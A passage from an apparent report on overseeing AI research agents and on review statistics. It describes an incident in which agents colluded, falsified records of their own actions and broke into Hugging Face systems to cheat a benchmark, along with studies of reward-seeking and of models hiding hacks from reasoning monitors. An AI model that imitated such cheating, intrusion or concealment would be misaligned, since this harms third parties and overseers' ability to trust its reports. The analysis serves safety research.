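The incident proves that agents can do this and shows some of the consequences. A company can't use it to estimate how often to expect such behavior, because the agents influenced one another. The 1,200 agents involved were a few percent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but they are closer to one observation than to 1,200 independent ones. Of the 533 that were active on the message board at the height of the attack, over 90% joined in. The total might have been close to zero if the first agent had never posted its request for help, and much higher if Hugging Face had responded more slowly.

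Percentages from the transcripts have a similar problem. In about 7% of them, the agent falsified the record of its own actions, in small tests of a way to fool the scoring program. But OpenAI chose these transcripts because the agents in them had used the message board or taken part in the intrusion, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents in general do this.

Estimating how often such incidents happen would require running the models again in similar situations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to do this and to search training records for earlier incidents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could not run the main model, and their agreement with OpenAI did not let them examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have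 both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and it made errors that they didn't notice for some time. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no human team could have covered the material in six days. They found no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out.

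### Weak judgment or a drive to score well

OpenAI attributes the incident in large part to goals the agents had learned, and calls cheating to pass the evaluation a primary driver. In a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and the training reinforced this behavior. The agents also rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible.

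Some agents sacrificed their own scores by volunteering for experiments that would probably ruin their tasks but might teach the others something about the scoring program. A drive to maximize their own scores therefore can't fully explain the agents' behavior. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorized communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. That training could also help explain why they were so willing to help one another.

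The agents' judgment was poor too. Most had already found the correct answers by cheating days before. They had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted those answers for full marks. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Many agents had joined it hoping to find something useful, without a clear idea of how it would help.

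The agents also misjudged who could give them permission. One agent stopped because it thought that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued, although the second had no more authority than it did.

Weak judgment and the drive to score well probably both contributed, and fixing only one would have led to different results depending on which. Without the drive to score well, the agents might have wasted days on impossible tasks but done little harm. Better research judgment alone could make a dishonest agent less reckless but harder to catch. These agents might have realized that their illegitimate answers would pass, submitted them and stopped. Hugging Face would not have been harmed, but OpenAI would have recorded successes on tasks that nobody could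 solve as intended, and might not have noticed.

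## Checking research that agents produce

In most bad research by agents, the agent tests a wrong idea and the result clears the threshold anyway, without any break-in or cheating. How often this happens depends on the quality of the ideas as well as the tests, so an agent with poor research taste makes more work for whoever checks its results.

### How weak ideas burden reviewers

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 ideas, of which 2% are good. Its tests pass 80% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones, which are conventional targets for a well-designed experiment. So 16 of the 20 good ideas pass, as do 49 of the 980 bad ones. The reviewer receives 65 positive results, of which 16, or about 25%, are real. If 20% of the ideas had been good, the reviewer would have received 200 positive results, of which 160, or 80%, would have been real. The tests are equally accurate in both cases, and a false result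 looks as convincing on paper as a real one.

The arithmetic is simpler with odds:

odds after the test = odds before × (share of good ideas that pass / share of bad ideas that pass).

Here each test that an idea passes multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. When 2% of ideas are good, the odds start at 1 to 49, and passing one test raises them to 16 to 49. Passing a second, independent test raises them to 256 to 49, a probability of 84%. The second round takes 65 more tests, one for each idea that passed the first, and rejects about three good ideas.

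Better taste can help nearly as much as an extra independent test. For example, raising the share of good ideas from 2% to 20% improves the starting odds from 1:49 to 1:4, a factor of about 12.

A second test is independent of the first if bad ideas that passed the first are no more likely than other bad ideas to pass the second. Repeating the same evaluation often doesn't provide an independent test. In the chatbot example, any idea that taught the chatbot to hedge would pass every time. Repetition does help catch false positives that come from luck, such as a favorable random seed, but in practice others come from flaws that the tests share.

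| Situation | Ideas that pass, on average | Real ones among them | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% good, one test | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 2% good, one test | 65 | 16 | 25% |
| 2% good, two independent tests | 15.3 | 12.8 | 84% |
| 2% good, same evaluation twice with identical results | 65 | 16 | 25% |
| 2% good, two tests, half of the false positives due to a shared flaw | 38.5 | 12.8 | 33% |
| 2% good, one test that passes only 17% of good ideas | 52.4 | 3.4 | 6% |

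The last row uses the shadow evaluations' example of an experiment too small to reliably detect its target effect. Small experiments miss most good ideas and make the few positive results less believable.

### What each check catches and misses

#### Pre-registration

The agent files its plan in a place where it can't edit the plan, and a supervisor later compares the report with the filed version. Without this step, an agent could try five versions of each idea and report the best. If each version of a bad idea has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the five passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. About 222 of the 980 bad ideas would then pass instead of 49.

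Pre-registration doesn't ensure that a hypothesis is worth testing or that a threshold is sensible. Kanke compared whether experiments passed their registered thresholds with reviewer models' judgments of the evidence. The reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed the threshold, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis. They found it inconclusive in 20% of those that passed. A supervisor who kept only the experiments that passed would discard useful findings and keep some inconclusive ones.

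#### Held-out tests

In the chatbot project, the supervisor could hold back 300 customer questions to catch methods that had only adapted to the development questions. Ideally, the supervisor scores the finished model on them only once, because the agent can learn a little about the hidden data from each extra submission, as in the weak-to-strong study. Asking a few customers whether the chatbot's answers had become more useful might expose the hedging chatbot, but testing it on new questions would not.

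#### Rerunning on a clean machine

Kanke deleted the results that came with each experiment and reran the evaluation on a machine the agent had never used. A rerun exposes numbers that the agent made up in its report and results that depend on a file left over from earlier work. Small experiments take little compute to rerun (about eight minutes of GPU time on average in this study), but repeating a large training run takes as much as the original.

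A rerun uses the agent's own code, so it repeats the agent's mistakes, including any result typed directly into the program. Of Kanke's 415 experiments, 412 finished the rerun and produced a number. The auditor models still judged that 18% of the experiments Claude Opus 5.5 coded were unsound, compared with 3% of those GPT-6.1 Sol coded.

#### Independent reimplementation

Someone who has not seen the code rewrites it from the description and checks whether the conclusion holds. This takes longer than a rerun but can reveal coding errors and steps that the report left out. It would probably have exposed the error in Trehan and Chopra's project, where a baseline received zeros instead of rewards, because a second programmer would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

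Implementing a plan a second time does not correct flaws in the plan itself. If both programmers measure cheerfulness by counting cheerful words, their results will agree even though the measure is poor. A second copy of the same model is also a poor choice of programmer. Bowkis and colleagues list shared weights, training data and training methods as reasons why the errors of AI researchers may coincide, so a person or a model from another developer would be a more independent check.

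#### Auditing the logs

An auditor compares the report with the record of what the agent did, including any runs the report leaves out. If a paper reports one successful training run and the log contains twelve failures of the same method, the paper is misleading even though its numbers are correct. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a classifier that read only finished papers was close to chance at detecting four kinds of flaw, but it did much better with logs and code. The study recommends that journals and conferences require logs and code for research by AI systems.

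Auditors also read the reasoning that agents write as they work, but this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the agents are doing. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

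Auditors should give more weight to the scaffold's record of commands and outputs than to the agent's explanation of them, provided that the agent couldn't edit the record. Even a perfect log contains no trace of an experiment that the agent should have run but never considered.

#### Expert review of a random sample

An expert who reads the whole project can catch a pointless question or unrealistic data, which the other checks aren't designed to detect. Experts can't read everything, so someone has to choose what they read. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent picks the most important papers, the supervisor has to trust its judgment about importance. Choosing papers at random avoids this and also lets the supervisor estimate how common serious flaws are.

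If 10% of papers have a serious flaw, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one of them. If only 1% do, the chance falls to 18%. If experts find no serious flaws in the 20 papers, they can rule out a rate above about 14% with 95% confidence, but only if they would have recognized every flaw. Sampling therefore works well for discovering that an agent is generally unreliable, but it can easily miss a single disastrous error.

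Expert review is also slow and inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took an expert days. They note that when NeurIPS compared its two committees, about half of the variation in scores was subjective. Having two experts review the same paper separately would at least show how much of a verdict is personal opinion.

### When output grows faster than review

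The best evidence on what happens when reviewers can't keep up comes from commercial software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, each engineer completed, and the company met it in ten months. Total changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

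| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes at the start, there were about 310 at the end. If the percentages use the same starting point, changes with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people did more careful reviewing. But changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment.

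Even so, developers later reverted, or undid, a slightly smaller share of changes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. Reverts don't measure unnoticed defects, service failures or code that will be hard to maintain. Developers may also have used AI for the safer changes.

The revert figures are moderately reassuring about the engineering part of research. People use software for preparing data or running training jobs every day and will notice many of its faults, so a laboratory may be able to review it lightly. But people can rely on a research conclusion without discovering that it is wrong. A team that mistakenly believes its chatbot has learned to recognize its own ignorance can plan a year of work around that belief without anything crashing. If nobody repeats the original experiment, nobody will withdraw the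 finding, so a low rate of withdrawn findings wouldn't show that the research is sound.

More output may not even increase the number of reliable findings. Suppose a laboratory's experts have time to read 65 results closely, and its agents go from testing 1,000 ideas to testing 3,000, of which 2% are still good. Now 195 results pass, and 48 of them are real. The experts can still read only 65 closely, which will include about 16 real ones, the same number as before. The other 130 go unread, unless the experts read all 195 less carefully.

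#### How much AI reviewers can add

AI reviewers are the obvious way to expand reviewing capacity, and people who have received their reviews are fairly positive about them. AAAI, a large AI conference, added AI reviews to its 2026 process. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey in which 53.9% of respondents found these reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But 49.4% thought the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of a paper.

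In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Points that only AI reviewers raised were correct 81.8% of the time. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only 46.3% of the human panel's specific criticisms. These results support adding an AI reviewer to a human panel, but not replacing the panel with AI reviewers.

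AI reviews are more useful for finding objections than for deciding whether work is good. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers raised many of the experts' objections but did not give them enough weight, and an older model in *SoundnessBench* approved nearly every weak proposal. A laboratory could ask an AI reviewer for a list of possible flaws and have a person decide which are fatal.

### Why research without a score is hard to oversee

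In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. "Number-go-up" research succeeds if it improves a metric. In "normal science", such as biology or most experimental machine learning, people ask whether an experiment was well run, what its results mean and what to test next. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people have no experiment or proof that can settle a question by the time they need the answer, so they can only think and argue.

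Alignment research includes number-go-up work, such as lowering a model's sycophancy score, and normal science, such as finding out why the model became sycophantic. It also includes conceptual work, which is part of arguing that a future system will be safe. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about the experimental work, because scientists have a good record of judging experiments and can run them on AI models quickly and in great detail. Conceptual work is more worrying, because people have a much weaker record of agreeing on it.

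Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic about work that depends on judgment, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. They warn that training on human approval favors subtle errors, and they cite evidence that dishonesty gets worse as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts.

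The experts who graded the shadow evaluations rejected both papers without difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but they worry mainly about later agents, which will do more complex work. Evaluators would then be in a state Carlsmith calls "cluelessness", unable to tell what to think of a piece of research at all. A persuasive paper that leaves a reviewer confident and wrong is more dangerous, because a reviewer who knows they are clueless can withhold approval.

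Slow feedback makes such mistakes more harmful. Bowkis and colleagues note that later experiments correct errors less well in psychology than in physics, because hypotheses are harder to verify. Agents could help correct errors faster by running more replications, but they could also build on an error faster than anyone corrects it. If 200 experiments in the following month rely on one wrong result, the conclusions of all 200 are in doubt, however well the agents ran the experiments.

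Getting more reviews helps less when the reviewers share blind spots. In the study of Nature-family papers, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. This overlap doesn't prove that AI reviewers miss the same things, but it is a reason not to count three AI reviews as three independent checks.

A body of research can also depend on one assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models form a personality. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers can be wrong.

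### Is judging easier than producing?

Reviewers can often recognize good work that they could not have done themselves. For example, many more mathematicians can follow a major proof than can find one. Carlsmith adds that anyone who thinks people could solve the alignment problem unaided must also think people could recognize a solution. At first, reviewers also only need to judge research at the level of the best human experts, not superhuman research, and only well enough to get agents to produce expert-level work reliably.

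Reviewers of human work rarely rely on the work alone, because they also know something about the process behind it, such as whether a colleague is careful and wants to find the truth. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one. If the suspect could easily invent such a story, its detail would be weak evidence. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) similarly argues that reviewers of academic papers should mostly ignore the writing, because AI now produces polished text on demand and a polished manuscript is no longer evidence of months of effort.

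Experts may also not be able to reliably judge research whose outcome they don't know. The safety researchers in *TASTE* initially agreed on which of two proposals was better only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Checking a proof is easier than finding it because mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid step, but researchers have no such agreement about what makes a research question important.

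#### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Ideally, each system points out flaws in the other's argument that the judge would have missed.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether reading a debate helps people correct their judgments, in experiments with a total of 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

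The improvement was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was still low for a choice between two answers. The percentages fit 53 correct answers out of 92, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%. Debate may have done little more than bring misinformed people's accuracy back to chance. A weighted combination of several judges' votes was more accurate, at 65.3%. Group discussion was less reliable. In groups that lacked diversity, lone dissenters switched from the right answer to the wrong one more often than the reverse.

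Of the two AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Both already got most answers right, so they had less room to improve than the human judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a format closer to research review. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic is free to agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Hearing from the critic as well as the proposer helped the judge in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

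The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit and rebuttals added nothing measurable, so a laboratory could try one good critic before running long debates.

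In the successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. When good ideas are rare, accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable than accepting more right ones. In the example of 1,000 ideas, halving the share of bad ideas that pass, from 5% to 2.5%, raises the share of positive results that are real from 25% to 40%. Raising the share of good ideas that pass from 80% to 90% increases that share only to 27%.

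Neither experiment shows that debate works for open research questions. The problems had known answers, and the critic could often point to something decisive, such as an input that made a program fail. If the critic instead objects that a dataset is unrealistic or a question is unimportant, the judge still faces the same difficult decision. Carlsmith doubts that even a large team of ordinary crowd workers could assess new research in string theory by listening to AI systems debate it.

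#### Decomposition

A supervisor can also split a difficult judgment into easier ones. To judge whether the chatbot study is convincing, a supervisor could ask separate people whether the examples resemble real questions, whether the comparison is fair, and whether the scoring program recognizes a hedged mistake. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a way to save human time by giving models the parts they are confident about and people the rest. This depends on good calibration, because the parts a model gets confidently wrong most need a person but won't be sent to one.

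Specialists can also contribute partial knowledge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses complementary labels, which mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. The specialist will never rule out an AI system's answer if it is right, and will rule it out a third of the time if it is wrong. So if specialists rule out the system's answer on 10% of questions, the system is wrong on about 30%. This method estimates how often the system is wrong, but doesn't identify all the wrong answers. It also requires a fixed list of possible answers, which open research questions seldom have.

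Some judgments are hard to divide into separate parts, and the people who assess the parts may lack the context they need. A statistician might approve a comparison without knowing that the test questions came from the training data. Bowkis and colleagues add that some parts will remain matters of judgment, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

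Putting the parts back together is even harder. A mathematical argument is sound if every step is sound, but experiments give only probabilities, so someone has to work out how far their errors overlap. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using a technique from safety engineering, in which analysts draw a network of the evidence and mark which findings depend on the same assumptions. This accounts only for the overlaps that people have noticed.

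They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people could check closely. The new experiments would score well if a separate agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. Reviewers would have much less to read, but a high score would show only that the new experiments agree with the old ones. If the same mistake ran through the original research, the new experiments could reproduce it and still score well.

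## Training models to judge research better

Developers could spare reviewers much of this work by training models to have better research judgment. Training has made models very good at writing code, but judgment is harder to train because feedback on it is scarce, slow and unreliable.

### Why code is easier to train than judgment

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. If a program's tests take ten seconds, one machine can produce about 120,000 scores in two weeks. The chatbot project from earlier sections produces one result in that time. Even that result doesn't show whether the team was right to study the chatbot's mistakes instead of its speed, because nobody ran the speed project.

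In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) use this contrast to explain why research agents have improved more slowly than coding agents. An agent can propose a change quickly, but finding out whether it works can take from hours to decades of GPU time.

The results are also noisy. Suppose one method is truly half a point more accurate than another, and each method's measured accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. If each method is run once, the worse one will score higher 36% of the time. Reducing that to 5% requires averaging 22 runs of each method.

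Reading papers doesn't help models much, either. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* that papers mostly record how a project ended and leave out the abandoned attempts.

Scarce feedback fits much of the evidence so far, but it can't be the whole explanation. In *TasteVal*, where every experiment returned a score, the best model chose experiments better than experts did, while in *TASTE*, where models got no feedback, they did little better than chance. The studies below also show that training on outcomes can improve judgment a great deal. But human researchers complete only a few dozen projects in a career, and many still develop good judgment. OpenAI's agents also failed at most complex inference code, even though it is fairly easy to check. A direct test would give one model equal amounts of feedback on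 code and on research choices, but none of the studies below does this.

### Learning from ideas that a machine has run

One remedy is to produce more feedback by running ideas automatically. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a model's written idea into code, runs it on GPUs and returns a score. In one of two test problems, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, the model looked for faster ways to train a small language model. In the other, it looked for better ways to teach a model mathematics by reinforcement learning.

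The first method, evolutionary search, leaves the model's weights unchanged. In each round, the model read earlier ideas with their scores and wrote 50 or 80 new ones. Some combined past successes, and others were deliberately different from earlier ideas. Within ten rounds, the best idea raised math accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the speedrun, training time fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was about 2.1 minutes.

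The second method changed the model itself. Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each idea with the others in its batch:

advantage = (idea's score − batch average) / standard deviation of the batch.

Training makes the model more likely to propose ideas with a positive advantage. On the mathematics problem, the average score rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, with failed runs counted as zero, but the best score in each batch did not improve. On the speedrun, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 of the 128 in the last.

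This happened because training favors ideas with a high average score. Suppose a safe idea always scores 50%, while a bold one crashes four times out of five and otherwise scores 70%. The bold idea averages 14%, so training discourages it. Yet a laboratory that tried 20 such bold ideas would have a 99% chance of getting at least one that scores 70%. Research often needs one excellent result more than many decent ones, so this reward taught the model to be cautious rather than to judge which ideas were promising. Si and colleagues tried several remedies, including penalizing similar ideas and rewarding longer reasoning, but saw no clear early gains.

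This feedback also took a lot of compute. Each batch on the speedrun used up to 1,024 GPUs for 25 minutes, or about 427 GPU-hours, so 68 batches would take about 29,000 GPU-hours. The model being studied had only 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### Predicting which of two ideas will work

Published results are a much cheaper source of feedback because other people have already paid for the experiments. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from Papers with Code, a former website that ranked methods on benchmarks. Each pair has a research goal and descriptions of two methods without their results. The model must predict which method scored higher.

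Mule and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples with known answers. For each pair, the training penalty is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The penalty is 0.69 when *P* is 50% and 0.11 when *P* is 90%.

A prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 25.3% before training, when it could reason first, and 77.1% after training to answer directly. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training.

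The trained model may have learned which kinds of method win on each leaderboard rather than how to judge research more generally, because its test ideas, though new to it, came from the same leaderboards as its training ideas. Newer methods also tend to score higher, and most of the trained models favored newer ideas on the easiest pairs. Rewording the ideas made little difference, which at least suggests the models weren't relying on exact phrases.

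### Choosing what to run

Foster and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used this kind of prediction in an agent. They didn't train a model for this, although they use the term "preference models". At each step, the agent writes 15 candidate programs, and an existing language model compares them in a knockout tournament. The agent runs only the winner in full. In a second version, the model first runs small pilot experiments for up to five minutes.

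On 20 machine learning tasks with 24 hours each, the normalized score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 with the tournament alone and to 0.729 with pilots. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748, so the two versions achieved about 42% and 70% of the possible gain from better selection. Both reached the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours. The statistical evidence for an improvement is fairly weak, since a guided run beat an unguided one on a random task about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals barely exclude 50%.

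Small experiments improved models' judgment more than extra thought did. On pairs of programs from earlier runs, where guessing would score 50%, three leading models chose the better program 65% to 67% of the time by reading alone. Five minutes of pilot experiments raised accuracy to 78.5%, and four hours raised it to 84.0%. An agent can therefore make up for some of its weak judgment with short trials, provided they resemble the full experiment.

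Foster and colleagues asked for rankings because models were unreliable at forecasting exact scores. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) similarly finds that models are better at predicting whether a change will help than at identifying which changes have large effects. This weakness matters because a laboratory with little computing power most needs to find the large effects.

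### Imitating researchers' decisions

The methods so far all need a performance score. Gong and colleagues instead use a project's Git history, the saved record of changes to its code, which often shows what researchers tried, replaced and gave up. A language model grouped these changes into research decisions, such as adding a baseline or testing a new component. The dataset contains 13,271 decisions from 599 projects, all with papers at NeurIPS between 2022 and 2025.

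Gong and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to predict researchers' next decision from their earlier ones. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a judge model gave each prediction up to two points for matching the part of the project the researchers changed and up to two for matching the kind of change. This second stage raised the average score from 1.20 to 1.51 out of 4.

A separate experiment suggests that the order of decisions contains useful information. Gong and colleagues had a model turn project histories into written advice for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With this advice, Flash-Lite's average score on the early decisions of new projects rose from 1.33 to 1.62. Advice from the finished papers did not raise the average score, and advice from the same histories in scrambled order barely raised it.

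But the reward measures how closely the model matches what researchers did, not whether they were right. Researchers later abandoned or replaced about 24% of the recorded decisions. A model can earn full marks for copying one of these mistakes and may earn nothing for suggesting something better. This training could bring a weak model closer to ordinary research practice but is unlikely to take a strong model beyond it.

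Citations are another signal that doesn't require a benchmark. *TIGER* (2026) describes earlier work by Tong and colleagues, who trained a judge on citation-based preferences and used its ratings to train a model that generates ideas. This method rewards ideas that will attract attention, and *TastyBench* had already raised doubts about citation speed as a measure of taste.

### Do the gains carry over?

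Mule and colleagues provide the best evidence on new fields. They tested their models on benchmarks outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, and on pairs that other researchers had built. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right in both orders.

| Model | Language benchmarks | Other fields | Independent set |
|---|---|---|---|
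| Qwen3-8B before training, with reasoning | 25.3 | 12.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B trained to answer directly | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B trained to reason first | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5, with no special training | 61.1 | 46.0 | not reported |

Part of the gain carried over to other fields, where the trained models did far better than the untrained Qwen3-8B. But the directly trained model lost its 16-point lead over GPT-5. GPT-5's score also fell, by 15 points, so the other fields were probably harder to predict. The directly trained model's score fell by 31 points, so about half of its drop may reflect skill specific to language benchmarks. Training a model to reason first gave lower scores than direct training in the familiar field but higher scores elsewhere, which is a reason to prefer it for research on new problems.

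The other studies provide less evidence about whether their results generalize. Foster and colleagues developed their method on image, video and audio tasks and then tested it on text and tables, so it isn't tied to one kind of data. However, they used only one scaffold and one benchmark. Si and colleagues did not test whether their best ideas work on larger models or other datasets.

None of this shows that training on scored outcomes improves judgment on questions without a score. Predicting which method wins a benchmark is different from deciding whether the benchmark matters. Gong and colleagues come closest to showing it, but they tested only similarity to other AI researchers' choices. A more convincing test would repeat the shadow evaluations with and without this training, using graders who don't know which agent wrote which paper.

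### Learning to please the grader

If nobody can score a research decision by its outcome, a developer can train the model on a human or AI reviewer's opinions. The model may then learn to predict what the reviewer likes instead of what makes good research, and nobody can tell the difference from its answers as long as the reviewer is right.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences.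 The measure is

gap = rate of a behavior when the grader favors it − rate when the grader opposes it.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

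Højmark and colleagues tested whether later versions simply absorb documents better. Using harmless choices of coding style, they set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another in pairs. The late version followed the grader's preference more than the early one did, while choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. A general increase in suggestibility is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the evidence comes from one training run of an old model, on mostly short coding tasks, and the trend was weak or mixed on two of the four main coding tests.

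Nobody has run this test on a model trained for research judgment, but the danger is that an agent would learn its reviewers' tastes, then propose experiments they find exciting and write conclusions they find careful. It would also do well on any test of judgment graded by similar reviewers, so such a test could not show whether training had improved its judgment. Rewards based on experimental results are safer because they don't depend on anyone's opinion, but an agent can still exploit a flawed measure. During early development, the models in Si and colleagues' speedrun repeatedly changed the program so that it leaked the words it was supposed to predict.

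#### The temptation to grade the reasoning

Because outcomes arrive so slowly, a developer might want to get far more feedback by grading each step of an agent's written reasoning. Mule and colleagues had trouble even with simple rewards for reasoning. They rewarded one model for correct predictions and for putting its reasoning in the right format. The model stopped reasoning but still received the format reward. When they penalized short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences.

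Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a more serious problem in a small training run, where a penalty for reward hacking accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

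If hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, the number that a monitor could not have found by reading the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

The same could happen with research judgment. If a developer penalized an agent for writing that it would stop early or choose an easy dataset, the agent might keep doing these things but stop writing about them. Auditors would then lose one of their best ways to find out why a project went wrong.

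### Would better judgment make oversight easier?

There is a strong case that training models to judge research better would help. In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, raising the share of good ones from 2% to 20% raised the share of positive results that were real from 25% to 80%. Reviewers would waste less time on pointless projects, and the same models could help them assess other agents' work.

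The case against this training is that judgment is the main skill in which people still lead, and supervisors depend on that lead when they overrule an agent. Suppose a reviewer rejects 70% of false results but also 20% of real ones. If 25 of every 100 results are real, the reviewer rejects about 53 false ones and 5 real ones, so 91% of the rejections are right. If training raises the number of real results to 80, the same reviewer rejects 14 false ones and 16 real ones, so most of the rejections are mistakes. Review still helps, because 91% of the results that pass are real, compared with 80% before review. But a company that saw its reviewers reject so much good work would be tempted to stop listening to them.

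Whether that would be a mistake depends on why the remaining results are false. If the agent makes honest errors, a company could reasonably accept a few more of them to avoid losing good work. If the agent has learned to please its graders, the remaining errors will be the most convincing ones, and better judgment would help it predict what reviewers will accept. In that case, the company might need human review most when the record of that review looked worst.

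Agents will probably overtake people in some parts of research judgment before others. The first is likely to be choosing experiments for a given question, because most of the training methods reward choices that an experiment can score. Supervisors can still check those choices against results, but they will have much less evidence about whether an agent has become better than they are at choosing the question.

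## Which decisions people keep

OpenAI says people still make its main research decisions. In September 2026 it wrote that people set its priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Udinmwen reports that in November the company still described people as central to AI development.

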